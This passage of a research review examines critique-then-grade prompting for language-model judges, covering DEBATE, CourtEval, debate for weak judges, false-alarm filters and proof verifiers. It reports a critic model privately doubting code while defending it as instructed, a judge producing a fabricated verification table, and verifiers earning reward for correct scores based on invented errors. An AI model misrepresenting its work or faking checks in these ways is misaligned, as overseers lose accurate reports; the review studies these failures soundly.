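These prompts differ in more than attitude. The adversarial prompt, unlike the neutral one, includes an instruction to reason step by step. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two milder devil's-advocate prompts also include it and did worse than the harshest one. A second difference, which is harder to rule out, is that the neutral and milder prompts all allow the Critic to stop if it finds the score acceptable, while the harshest prompt, as printed, does not. A critic that rarely stops gives the Scorer more rounds to reconsider, and more rounds improved the results anyway. Running every version for the same number of rounds would show how much of the gain comes from hostility. The scale of harshness is also doubtful, since the "moderately negative" prompt includes an instruction to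 assess the scores "leniently".

The main limitation for critique-then-grade prompting is that DEBATE's Critic attacks the score, not the text, so it can push the grade up as well as down. In both worked examples that Kim, Kim and Yoon print, the devil's advocate defends the text and the grade rises. In one, the Scorer gave 1 out of 5 for fluency to a football summary with lower-case names and a stray space. The devil's advocate objected that the errors were trivial and the meaning clear, and the grade rose to 5, matching the human raters. With the neutral critic, it rose only to 2. In the other, a chat reply about the United Nations and aliens went from 1 to 3 for engagement, again matching the human raters. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of such systems, gives the opposite example, in which the Critic points out that the Scorer was too lenient on factual errors.

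Two examples are weak evidence, but the overall scores are consistent with them. DEBATE's average scores, calculated from the paper's score distributions, are within about 0.12 points of the human raters' averages on all four SummEval criteria, slightly higher on two and slightly lower on two. An adversary that only lowered grades would probably not have produced this pattern. DEBATE is good evidence for making a model defend a hasty grade, but much weaker evidence for giving a grader a one-sided list of faults.

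### CourtEval: adding a defender

*CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) adds a Defender because a hostile critic might push grades too low. A Grader scores the text, a Critic challenges the score, and the Defender criticises the Critic's argument. The Grader reads both arguments and scores the text again, with a Controller relaying the messages throughout. In one example, the Grader gave a summary 3 for coherence, the Critic argued for 1 and the Defender for 2. The Grader then changed its score to 2, which matched the human score.

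With GPT-4o on SummEval, Kumar and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of 0.517 for G-Eval, 0.592 for DEBATE and 0.621 for CourtEval. On Topical-Chat, the figures are 0.622, 0.685 and 0.736. They did not test CourtEval without its Defender. DEBATE is the closest to such a version, but its prompts are different. The only part of CourtEval's design they varied was the number of rounds. On a random 30% of SummEval, results improved up to the fourth round and then levelled off.

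There is also a problem with the numbers. Kumar and colleagues say that they ran the recent baselines, including DEBATE, themselves. The table lists their GPT-4o results on SummEval beside the GPT-4 results that Kim, Kim and Yoon published a year earlier.

| Spearman correlation | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEBATE with GPT-4 (Kim, Kim and Yoon) | 0.610 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.593 |
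| DEBATE with GPT-4o (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.605 | 0.638 | 0.538 | 0.588 |
| CourtEval with GPT-4o (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.634 | 0.669 | 0.564 | 0.617 |

In every cell, to three decimal places, the second row equals the first times 0.992, and the third equals the first times 1.04. The same factors reproduce the Kendall correlations. The G-Eval results equal the earlier G-Eval results times 0.97, and the results for ChatEval, the system of judges with different roles, equal the earlier ChatEval results times 0.992. With Gemini on Topical-Chat, CourtEval beats DEBATE by exactly 0.010 on every criterion, for both reported correlations. Separate runs with different models and methods should not produce such regular patterns, and Kumar and colleagues do not explain them. Without an explanation, the SummEval figures should not count as evidence that a defender helps, or as a replication of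 DEBATE.

Using a Defender is also slow and expensive. Each round takes about three times as long as a single judgement, so four rounds take about 12 times as long. Kumar and colleagues put the cost at $0.0377 for one text on one criterion, which comes to about $240 for all of SummEval. Even with a Defender, the system was often too harsh. It lowered fluency scores heavily for minor capitalization and punctuation errors, and for informal phrases that suited sports writing. It gave one summary a 2 for coherence because the transitions between sentences were abrupt, while people gave it a 4.

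### Lower scores and better rankings

Harsh instructions can change the level, spread and order of a judge's scores, but only a change in order can affect the Spearman correlation with human ratings. A prompt that turns scores of 3, 4 and 5 into 1, 3 and 5 doubles the spread but leaves the ranking the same. A wider spread improves the ranking only when it correctly orders texts that the judge had scored the same.

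*LLM-as-a-Judge*, written by Overton for a University of Idaho site, shows how easily a prompt can change the level and spread of a judge's scores. Overton had the model gpt-oss-120b rate four models' explanations of their answers on a sentiment-analysis task, using 400 observations and nine criteria. The plain prompt already asked for very critical evaluations, but the scores clustered near the top of the five-point scale. When Overton added three lines telling the judge to be harsh but fair, scores fell on eight of the nine criteria for every model, and their spread widened. On relevance, nearly every explanation still received full marks.

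The order of the models changed too. Under the plain prompt, their averages over the nine criteria were almost tied, between 4.52 and 4.55. Under the harsh prompt, they ranged from 4.30 to 4.39, and gpt-oss, which judged all the explanations, including its own, dropped from second place to last. Most of its drop came from coherence, where its average fell from 4.86 to 3.63, while the other three models lost about half a point or less. The harsh prompt may have exposed a real weakness, or gpt-oss may have penalized its own style too heavily. Overton collected no human ratings, so the experiment can't show which.

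Song and colleagues did have human ratings, and they used newer models than DEBATE did: three sizes of Gemma 3, two of Qwen3.5, and GPT-4o-mini. They compared a single judge, a single judge told to be strict, and two kinds of debate. In both kinds of debate, two judges read each other's scores and reasons over four rounds, and the software averaged their final scores. The table averages results over the six models. Error is the root-mean-square difference from the human score, in points on the five-point scale, so lower is better.

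| Set-up | Essays: error | Essays: Spearman | Summaries: error | Summaries: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.64 | 0.504 | 0.68 | 0.458 |
| Single judge, told to be strict | 0.97 | 0.499 | 0.88 | 0.447 |
| Debate, two judges with the same prompt | 0.73 | 0.451 | 0.69 | 0.447 |
| Debate, one strict and one lenient judge | 0.94 | 0.424 | 0.81 | 0.409 |

Telling the judges to be strict made their grades much less accurate and barely changed the ranking. They already gave lower scores than people did, and the strict role lowered their average essay score from 3.35 to 2.73. When a strict judge was paired with a lenient one, the score they agreed on was well below the midpoint of the scores they gave alone, and the ranking got worse. The error increased further when the judges exchanged only their reasons and not their scores. Song and colleagues also tried giving the two roles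 to different models, but none of the four pairings matched the best single judge.

On SummEval, an adversarial role improved the ranking in one study and worsened it in another. The studies used different models, and apart from GPT-4o-mini, whose size is not public, Song and colleagues tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters. The roles also differed. A strict judge only pushes the grade down, while DEBATE's devil's advocate can push it up or down. An adversarial critic in critique-then-grade prompting resembles the strict judge because it only lists faults, but unlike the strict judge, it affects the final score only through how the grader uses that list.

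## How the grader uses the critique: checking it or taking it on trust

A grader can check each problem the critic lists against the text, or it can believe or disbelieve the critic without checking. In the example of the free buses, the critic complained that passenger numbers rose 9%, not 12%. A grader that checks this finds in the article that 9% was the figure for the first month, and drops the complaint. A grader that believes the critic lowers the grade for an error that isn't there. One that disbelieves the critic avoids that mistake but also ignores a real error the critic found, the false statement that the council has already voted.

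A grader that accepts every fault the critic reports can be no more precise than the critic, and it gains nothing from the critique if it ignores them all. Checking each reported fault can work better than either, because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. For example, finding an input that breaks a program may take a long search, while tracing the program on that input may take only a few lines.

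### Testing a single critique on code and logic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The stronger model answered a problem, and a second copy of it, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. The weaker model then decided whether the answer was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether an answer is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. Working alone, the stronger models solved 61% to 74% of the problems. The judges solved 52% to 65% of the programming tasks, but only 13% and 29% of the puzzles.

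The judge worked in four formats: the answer alone, the answer with its author's speeches defending it (consultancy), the answer with the critic's first message, and a full debate, in which the author and critic also exchanged two rounds of speeches. The third format is critique-then-grade prompting with a verdict of right or wrong instead of a score. Comparing it with the first isolates the effect of the critique.

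The table shows both comparisons in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Full debate compared with one-sided defence | Critique compared with answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 |
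| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The critique helped a great deal on three pairs and made no significant difference on the other two. On those three, it worked as well as full debate, and the two formats led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of answers. The rebuttals mostly added cost. With Claude Opus, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle, compared with $0.76 for a critique and verdict and $0.43 for a verdict on the answer alone.

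The size of the gain is fairly certain for the larger Qwen pair (a 95% interval of 14.6 to 22.5 points) but not for the puzzles, where the interval for Claude Opus is 3.6 to 24.0. Extra text doesn't explain the gain on code. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two authors, each defending its own answer, macro-F1 did not change significantly on the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points on the smaller one.

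### The critic's advantage over the judge

All five of the stronger models were better at judging answers than at producing them, so this alone can't explain why the critique helped only three of the judges. The gain depended on whether the critic's verdicts were more accurate than the judge's own verdicts from the answer alone. On the larger Qwen pair, the critic's macro-F1 was about 0.86, calculated from the paper's error rates, compared with 0.66 for the judge alone. On the gpt-oss pair, the critic was less accurate than the judge, scoring about 0.73 compared with the judge's 0.79.

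The next table shows the errors behind these figures. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of all answers that were wrong but accepted, and the second is the percentage that were right but rejected.

| Stronger model / judge | Judge alone | Critic | Judge with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 7.2 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 8.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 |
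| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 20.2 / 1.7 | 19.2 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 17.3 / 3.0 | 14.9 / 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.0 / 10.7 | 11.1 / 11.4 |

With the larger Qwen pair, the critique helped as expected, and the judge accepted less than half as many wrong answers. With Claude Opus, the judge on its own rejected many correct grids, probably because it could solve few of the puzzles itself. The critic's agreement almost eliminated this error, but the judge also accepted slightly more wrong answers than before.

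This benefit depended on the critic being free to agree, because an adversarial critic would not have reassured the judge. The prompt described the exercise as a collaborative review and warned the critic that it would lose if it disagreed with a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues recommend letting critics agree and having them aim their objections at claims the judge can check. Their results support using a critic that looks for errors and reports honestly when it finds none, but they don't show what a purely adversarial critic would do.

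The table also gives reason to doubt how much the judge contributed. On the three pairs where the critique helped, the judge's final error rates were within one percentage point of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. When the two disagreed, the judge must have been right only about as often as the critic.

### Did the judges check?

Elasky and colleagues argue that the critic must be accurate and that the judge must also treat its statements as claims to verify. They had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had worked through the problem itself, such as by tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule. The table shows the percentage of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had done so.

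| Stronger model / judge | Answer alone | One-sided defence | Critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two weakest judges of code did less of their own checking when they were given a critique. With the answer alone, gpt-oss-20B checked the answer itself in two-thirds of its correct verdicts. With a critique, it did so in one-sixth and mostly summarised the critique.

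No human checked the reviewer's labels behind these rates, and the code figures come from samples of roughly 50 to 90 verdicts each. The drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large for sampling error to explain, but it is harder to establish whether checking caused the gains. The judges that stopped checking also had critics with no real advantage, so the critic's accuracy could explain the whole pattern. Separating the two explanations would require a judge that ignores a good critic or one that carefully checks a poor one.

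The worked cases show more directly what checking can do. In one programming task, the program is given two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, because the root's subtree contains all *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The submitted code set the lower limit at *n*, so it accepted some totals too small for any tree. When the judge saw only the answer, it traced the task's three examples and one trivial case, then accepted the code. After the debate, it tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, for which no tree exists. The code printed "Yes" and a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected it.

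Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the lower bound. But in the transcript they print, the critic's stated position was that the code had no correctness bugs. It derived the bound only in its reasoning, which the software left visible before the critic's first message. There it wrote that the code might be wrong, but that it would defend the code anyway because it had been instructed not to change position. The judge ruled that both the answer and the critic were wrong. It may have taken the bound from the critic's visible reasoning, or it may have been alerted by a faulty check in the critic's first message, which treated *n* = 2 and *s* = 2 as possible.

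A puzzle with Claude Opus was similar. The proposed grid had 165 wrong cells out of 400. The critic suspected that the grid should not contain a second copy of the input, but it could not produce a corrected version, so it dropped the objection and agreed with the answer. The judge took up the dropped objection, checked it against all five example grids, and rejected the answer. In both cases, checking helped the judge overrule a critic that had endorsed a wrong answer. Both cases also suggest that a critic should report its unresolved doubts, labeled as unresolved, instead of leaving them out.

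In the case that failed, from the gpt-oss pair, the code printed 4 instead of 1 for the input *n* = 0. The critic raised this input in its final speech but wrongly stated that the program would print 0. The judge then drew up a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for *n* = 0 and correctly printed 1, although the code contained no such rule. The judge dismissed the critic with a stated confidence of 99%. Its table looked like verification, so telling a judge to check the critique may produce only the appearance of a check. The objection also came late in the debate, so a single critique might not have included it.

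Critics make the same kind of mistake. In another task, the critic traced correct code but skipped the line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program failed one of the task's own examples. When the author pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace. Critics wrongly objected to 3.0% to 10.7% of all programming answers, but to less than 2% of puzzle answers. Elasky and colleagues think a reader that can't run a program can easily believe a false account of what it does, while a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several examples.

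Checking can also be too narrow. According to Claude Opus's review, when judges accepted wrong grids, they had checked the answer against the author's rule without testing the rule itself in 89% to 100% of cases. A grader that only goes through the critic's list would have a similar weakness, because it would not look for faults the critic missed.

Code and puzzles have one right answer, and Elasky and colleagues do not claim their results carry over to open-ended work. A critique of an essay or summary usually mixes different kinds of claims. A grader can check a reported misquotation against the source, but it can't check a complaint that a paragraph is dull in the same way. It can find the paragraph and consult the rubric, but then it has to rely on the critic's opinion or its own.

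### The effect of a sceptical prompt

One way to make a grader check a critique is to tell it to be sceptical. The original prompt for the programming judges did this with four instructions: trace the code on an example, treat the author's defence as biased, require a specific failing input before rejecting an answer, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed all four and ran the Qwen judge again. They also replaced that judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written the answers and critiques. The table gives the macro-F1.

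| Judge | Prompt | Answer alone | With critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Sceptical | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Sceptical | 0.801 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 |

The result with a critique was the same for every judge and prompt, so the gain varied only because the results without a critique did. For the smaller judge, the critique added 18.5 points with the sceptical prompt and 10.1 with the simpler one. Nearly half of the larger gain came from the sceptical prompt making that judge worse on its own. With the larger judge, the gain was about 5 points. A critic adds less as the grader gets better, and a study that uses a poor prompt for the judge working alone will overstate the critic's value.

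The reason the sceptical prompt did harm is less clear. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an informal account of the work, Elasky and colleagues write that the prompt made the judge reject far more correct answers. In one transcript that fits this explanation, the judge rejected correct code, which both the author and the critic had endorsed, because of a supposed bug that a line of the code specifically prevents. But under the sceptical prompt, the Qwen judge that saw only the answer rejected correct code in just 4.7% of cases. Eliminating those errors would have raised its macro-F1 to about 0.71, still below the 0.746 it reached with the simpler prompt, so the simpler prompt must also have made it accept fewer wrong answers. The sceptical prompt's last two instructions may be responsible, since they made the judge sceptical of objections rather than of answers.

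The simpler prompt did not help every model. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.72 with the answer alone and from 0.77 to 0.71 with a critique. Formatting may explain part of the drop, because the model also returned more verdicts that the software could not read.

### One-sided argument

A list of faults is a one-sided argument, which can persuade a judge whether or not it is right. The authors' defences in Elasky and colleagues' experiment persuaded the puzzle judges in this way. With a defence to read, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 2.5% of correct grids instead of 21.0%, but it accepted 27.7% of wrong ones instead of 16.0%. A one-sided attack might have the opposite effect, leading a judge to reject more bad answers but also more good ones.

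Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured this kind of persuasion in people. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. (They also tested climate claims, but only with model judges.) Participants gave a first verdict, then discussed the claim over three rounds, either with one GPT-4o adviser or with two that argued opposite sides. The single adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, so it was wrong about half the time.

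With one adviser, participants' accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. With two opposing advisers, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The cases most relevant to a critic are those where the single adviser opposed the participant's first verdict. In these cases, participants corrected 74.7% of their wrong verdicts when the adviser was right, but abandoned 50.7% of their correct ones when it was wrong. This suggests they could tell good arguments from bad to some extent. But because participants were usually right to begin with, an adviser that opposed them was usually wrong, and these advisers led them to correct 62 verdicts and abandon 71 correct ones.

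If *q* is the share of opposing arguments that are right, such an adviser improves accuracy when

0.747*q* > 0.507(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above about 40%. In this experiment it was 37%. Readers might respond differently to an adviser they knew to be reliable, so the threshold is specific to this experiment. It does show that an adviser can be right fairly often and still do harm if its readers don't check.

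Some language models are at least as easy to mislead. Qwen2.5-7B judged 70.7% of the Covid claims correctly after a debate but only about 52%, barely better than guessing, with advice from a single adviser.

Rahman and colleagues' results favour hearing both sides, which is the reason for adding a defender, but Elasky and colleagues found that argument after the critic's first message added nothing. The results may differ because Rahman and colleagues' adviser had to argue for its assigned side, while Elasky and colleagues' critic chose its own position and was usually right. A critic that must attack every text is more like the adviser, so it is more important to pair it with an opponent or a grader that checks the critique.

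### The tone of the critique

A grader that takes criticism on trust may also respond to how forcefully the critic words it. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, compared polite and stern critiques, but the models in their experiments revised their own answers rather than grading someone else's text. The critic was not given the right answers and checked only whether a model's reasoning supported its conclusion.

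On questions about cause and effect, the stern tone led models to abandon more correct answers but also to fix more errors. Five models revised 1,130 answers under each tone. After polite critiques, they abandoned 100 correct answers and fixed 154 errors, a net gain of 54. After stern ones, they abandoned 149 and fixed 188, a net gain of 39. The stern tone made GPT-3.5 much more likely to abandon correct answers and no more likely to fix errors, while tone made almost no difference to GPT-4o.

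Stern critiques worked better than polite ones on school-level maths problems that came with a confident but false hint about the answer. Across six models and about 3,000 trials per tone, models abandoned 88 correct answers after polite critiques and 32 after stern ones, and fixed about the same number of errors with either tone. Chang and Geng's figures for the overall benefit of stern critiques are inconsistent, with one set implying a net gain of 14 correct answers and another about 124. The critiques also differed in more than tone. In the examples they print, the polite critic often brings up the false hint. In one, it asks whether the hint means that the model has missed a setup fee, and the model then invents one. The harm from the polite critiques may therefore have come from pointing to a wrong answer rather than from their tone.

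The results on cause and effect depend on which model marked the answers. Criticism produced a net gain for four of the five models when GPT-4o was the marker, but only Llama 3.3 70B still gained when the stronger GPT-5.2 marked the same answers. The findings also apply less directly to critique-then-grade prompting than to systems such as DEBATE, because a grader that reads the critique before scoring has no earlier score to change. A forceful critique could still influence its first score.

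## False alarms and the steps that remove them

A grader that can't check a complaint can still treat the fact that the critic complained as a sign that something is wrong. How much that sign is worth depends on how often the critic also complains about sound texts. Let *b* be the share of texts with a serious flaw, *h* the share of flawed texts that the critic flags, and *f* the share of sound texts that it flags. After a complaint, the chance that the text is flawed is

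*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose 30% of texts have a serious flaw. If a critic flags 80% of the flawed texts and 20% of the sound ones, the chance that a flagged text is flawed is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. If it flags 95% of the flawed texts and 70% of the sound ones, it catches more flaws, but the chance that a flagged text is flawed is only 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.49), or 37%. If it flags every text, the chance stays at 30%.

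Changing the prompt alone can move a model from one of these cases to the other. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one. With one prompt, the model only had to answer yes or no. With a longer prompt, a model that answered no also had to explain the fault and fix the program. The table applies the 30% assumption to GPT-4o's results on one of the three test sets.

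| Critic | Flags flawed | Flags sound | Chance of a flaw after a complaint | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective (invented figures) | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Fault-finding (invented figures) | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no only | 98% | 26% | 61% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and fix | 100% | 73% | 37% | 0% |

The longer prompt eliminated the last few missed bugs but made GPT-4o's complaints much less informative. Other models changed less, with Gemini 2.0 Flash going from rejecting 26% of the correct programs to 34%. Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the models' reasons for rejecting correct code. Nearly half were broad claims of faulty logic, often without an input that would make the program fail, and 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task.

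A critic that has to report a fault in every text can still help the grader if its complaints are specific enough to check. Suppose that 30% of texts are flawed and that the critic names the real flaw in 80% of those. Suppose also that the grader confirms 90% of the real faults it checks and 10% of the false ones. A confirmed complaint then raises the chance that a text is flawed from 30% to 76%, and an unconfirmed one lowers it to 11%. All of this information comes from the check, because the critic complains about every text whether or not it is flawed.

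Mahmud (2026) found a real case of this in *RTLReviewBench*. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of circuit designs written in Verilog, seeing one design at a time. Each pair had one correct design and one buggy one. GPT-4.1 rejected 98% of the buggy designs but also 59% of the correct ones. If 30% of designs were buggy, a rejection would raise the chance of a bug only from 30% to 42%. But when a design had a bug, GPT-4.1 usually found it. An audit attributed only eight or nine of its 112 correct rejections to false technical claims. A reader able to tell real bugs from invented ones could therefore learn a lot from GPT-4.1's reviews.

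### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

False alarms are a bigger problem when real failures are rare. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, and a judge catches every fault but wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs, only about 9% of its flags are correct. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each of the company's language-model judges looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or unearned praise. Flagged outputs go to an analyst, who decides whether the product needs to change. Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not corroborate 94% of the flags.

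The team made three changes to 21 of these judges. Sixteen became panels, in which the same model judges the output up to three, four or five times and flags it only if every run fails it. The team also chose the best model for each judge and softened most of the rubrics. Under the new rubrics, some judges pass anything that is a matter of opinion, some fail an output only if the fault dominates it, and some assess the output as a whole instead of failing it on any one checklist item. For example, under the old rubric for unearned praise, a response could fail for three admiring phrases even if it also gave the student specific corrections. The new rubric requires at least five, and they must visibly crowd out the teaching.

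On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number reviewers confirmed as real rose from 24 to 43. Precision therefore rose from 0.6% to 49%. Two judges, one for shallow answers and one for AI-sounding prose, had produced about 61% of the original flags, so much of the improvement came from fixing those two. Precision on new material may be lower, because the team chose its settings using the same cases. The team also audited the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand.

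The team also tested for missed problems, because a judge could avoid false alarms by never flagging anything. It wrote 570 examples of severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge. In one, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay, and the AI gives feedback on the essay without addressing them. The team rejected one softened safety rubric because the judge using it passed a similar case. The final judges caught all 570 failures, while the old judges each caught between 73% and 100% of theirs.

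This test set guards only against gross misses, because it contains no moderate or borderline failures. The team also kept a case only if several model judges agreed with the human reviewers that it was a failure, which made a high score more likely. The smallest sets are weak evidence too, since a judge that catches 12 out of 12 failures could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

Rohlfs and colleagues did not run a controlled test of how much each change contributed. On three of the judges, going from one run to a unanimous panel of three cut flags by about 40%, far less than the overall fall of 98%. Five judges still use a single run, so their whole improvement came from the rubric and the choice of model. One of these, for reading level, went from flagging 11% of cases to none. The project's records suggest that the rubric changes accounted for most of the improvement.

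### Checking each problem before it counts

MagicSchool's new rubric for unearned praise also requires the judge to have something it can quote. In critique-then-grade prompting, a filter between the critic and the grader can apply the same requirement to every problem the critic lists. Software first searches the text for each quotation and drops any problem whose quotation isn't there. Each remaining problem then goes to a separate model call, which uses the text, the sources and the rubric to decide whether the passage is wrong and whether the rubric penalises it. Only confirmed problems go to the grader. An omission has no passage to quote, so the critic has to quote the rubric line or source passage that calls for the missing material.

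In the free-bus example, the false complaint about the 12% rise would pass the quotation search because the summary contains that figure. Requiring a quotation therefore removes complaints that cite invented passages, but the second check is needed to catch misreadings.

Unlike a sceptical prompt or a defender like CourtEval's, the filter hides rejected complaints from the grader, so they can't influence the grade. For code, Jin and Chen propose a stronger check, which runs the original program and the reviewer's corrected version on the same tests to see whether the correction fixes anything. Essays and summaries have no equivalent test, so the check relies on another reading of the text, which can also be wrong.

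### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier and its checker

The most developed version of this check comes from grading mathematical proofs, where a correct conclusion doesn't guarantee a correct argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, describes any errors and then assigns a score, all in a single call. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a severe gap scores 0.

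Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, and training rewarded the verifier for scoring close to them. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ the verifier's, the reward was

*R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

This reward doesn't depend on which errors the verifier reports. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 because of a nonexistent error still gets the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade the verifier's analysis. It goes back to the proof and checks whether each reported error exists and whether the errors justify the score. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported errors are false and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if the score or the wording is wrong. The experts graded a set of analyses to train this model. The verifier's reward then became

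*R* = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta,

where *R*_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, a correct score based entirely on invented errors now earns nothing.

On proofs held out from training, the check raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, but the scores agreed with the experts' grades no better than before. The rise in quality is somewhat uncertain, because the meta-verifier measured it and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high marks from the meta-verifier.

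The meta-verifier checks only for false alarms. Its instructions tell it to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. In training, *R*_score penalises these misses. A filter in a prompting pipeline has no such penalty, so it can only remove problems from the critic's list.

Shao and colleagues later used the two models to label new proofs without human help, in a procedure closer to critique-then-grade prompting. The verifier analyses each proof many times. Every analysis that reports errors goes through several meta-verifications and counts only if a majority confirm it. The proof's label is the lowest score it received, provided enough confirmed analyses gave that score. If no analysis finds a genuine error, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is discarded. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.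 Shao and colleagues report that its labels matched expert judgement well, but give no figure. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human scored 90, but that result doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

### Proof graders in 2026

Proof-writing systems now often include a separate verifier. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) cites Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, in which one part writes a proof, another verifies it and a third revises it.

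*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often proof graders reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Eleven models judged 888 model-written proofs and explained their verdicts, and another model compared the explanations with experts' notes. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but gave a sound reason for only 55%.

Kong and colleagues also trained a smaller verifier in two ways and tested both versions on 94 new proofs. When training rewarded only correct verdicts, the verifier rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs and accepted 65.5% of the valid ones. When training also rewarded sound reasons, it rejected 72.1% and accepted 66.1%. Checking the reasons may improve the verdicts too, contrary to what Shao and colleagues found. But the difference in rejections is fewer than five proofs, and the model that checked the reasons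 had an easier task than DeepSeek's meta-verifier because it could consult the experts' notes.

A checker should test whether a fault matters as well as whether it exists. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of valid proofs to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Many of these omissions were real, so a checker that only confirmed that they existed would have accepted the complaints.

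*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests an agent that must confirm a flaw before it rejects a proof. The agent caught the fatal error in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. It did not pass the other three because they left some conventions unstated. GPT-5.4, judging each proof as a whole, accepted invalid proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones. These results are promising, but 21 proofs are too few to establish an error rate.

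### What the remedies cost in missed problems

Allowing the critic to report no problems seems to make it miss few additional errors. All 12 of Mahmud's reviewers were free to call a design correct, and 11 of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. Mahmud did not test them without this option, so its exact effect on missed bugs is unknown. Even with the option, the reviewers still raised false alarms, rejecting from 2% to 59% of the correct designs depending on the reviewer.

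The order of the reviewer's output also affected accuracy. The standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. Reversing the order raised accuracy by an average of 8 points for three models. Also telling them to trace the circuit step by step brought the gain to between 11 and 16 points, mostly by reducing false rejections, but the same instruction did not help when the verdict still came first. Jin and Chen's longer prompt demanded a yes or no before the explanation, which may be part of why it did so much harm. Critique-then-grade prompting avoids this problem as long as the critic doesn't open with a verdict.

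Requiring several critics to agree discards more real errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts. Only 41% of the planted errors found by either Claude or GPT-5.4 were found by both. For two reviews by the same model, the figure was 52%. Keeping only the errors that both reviewers reported would therefore discard about half of the real errors they found. These figures are rough, because Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

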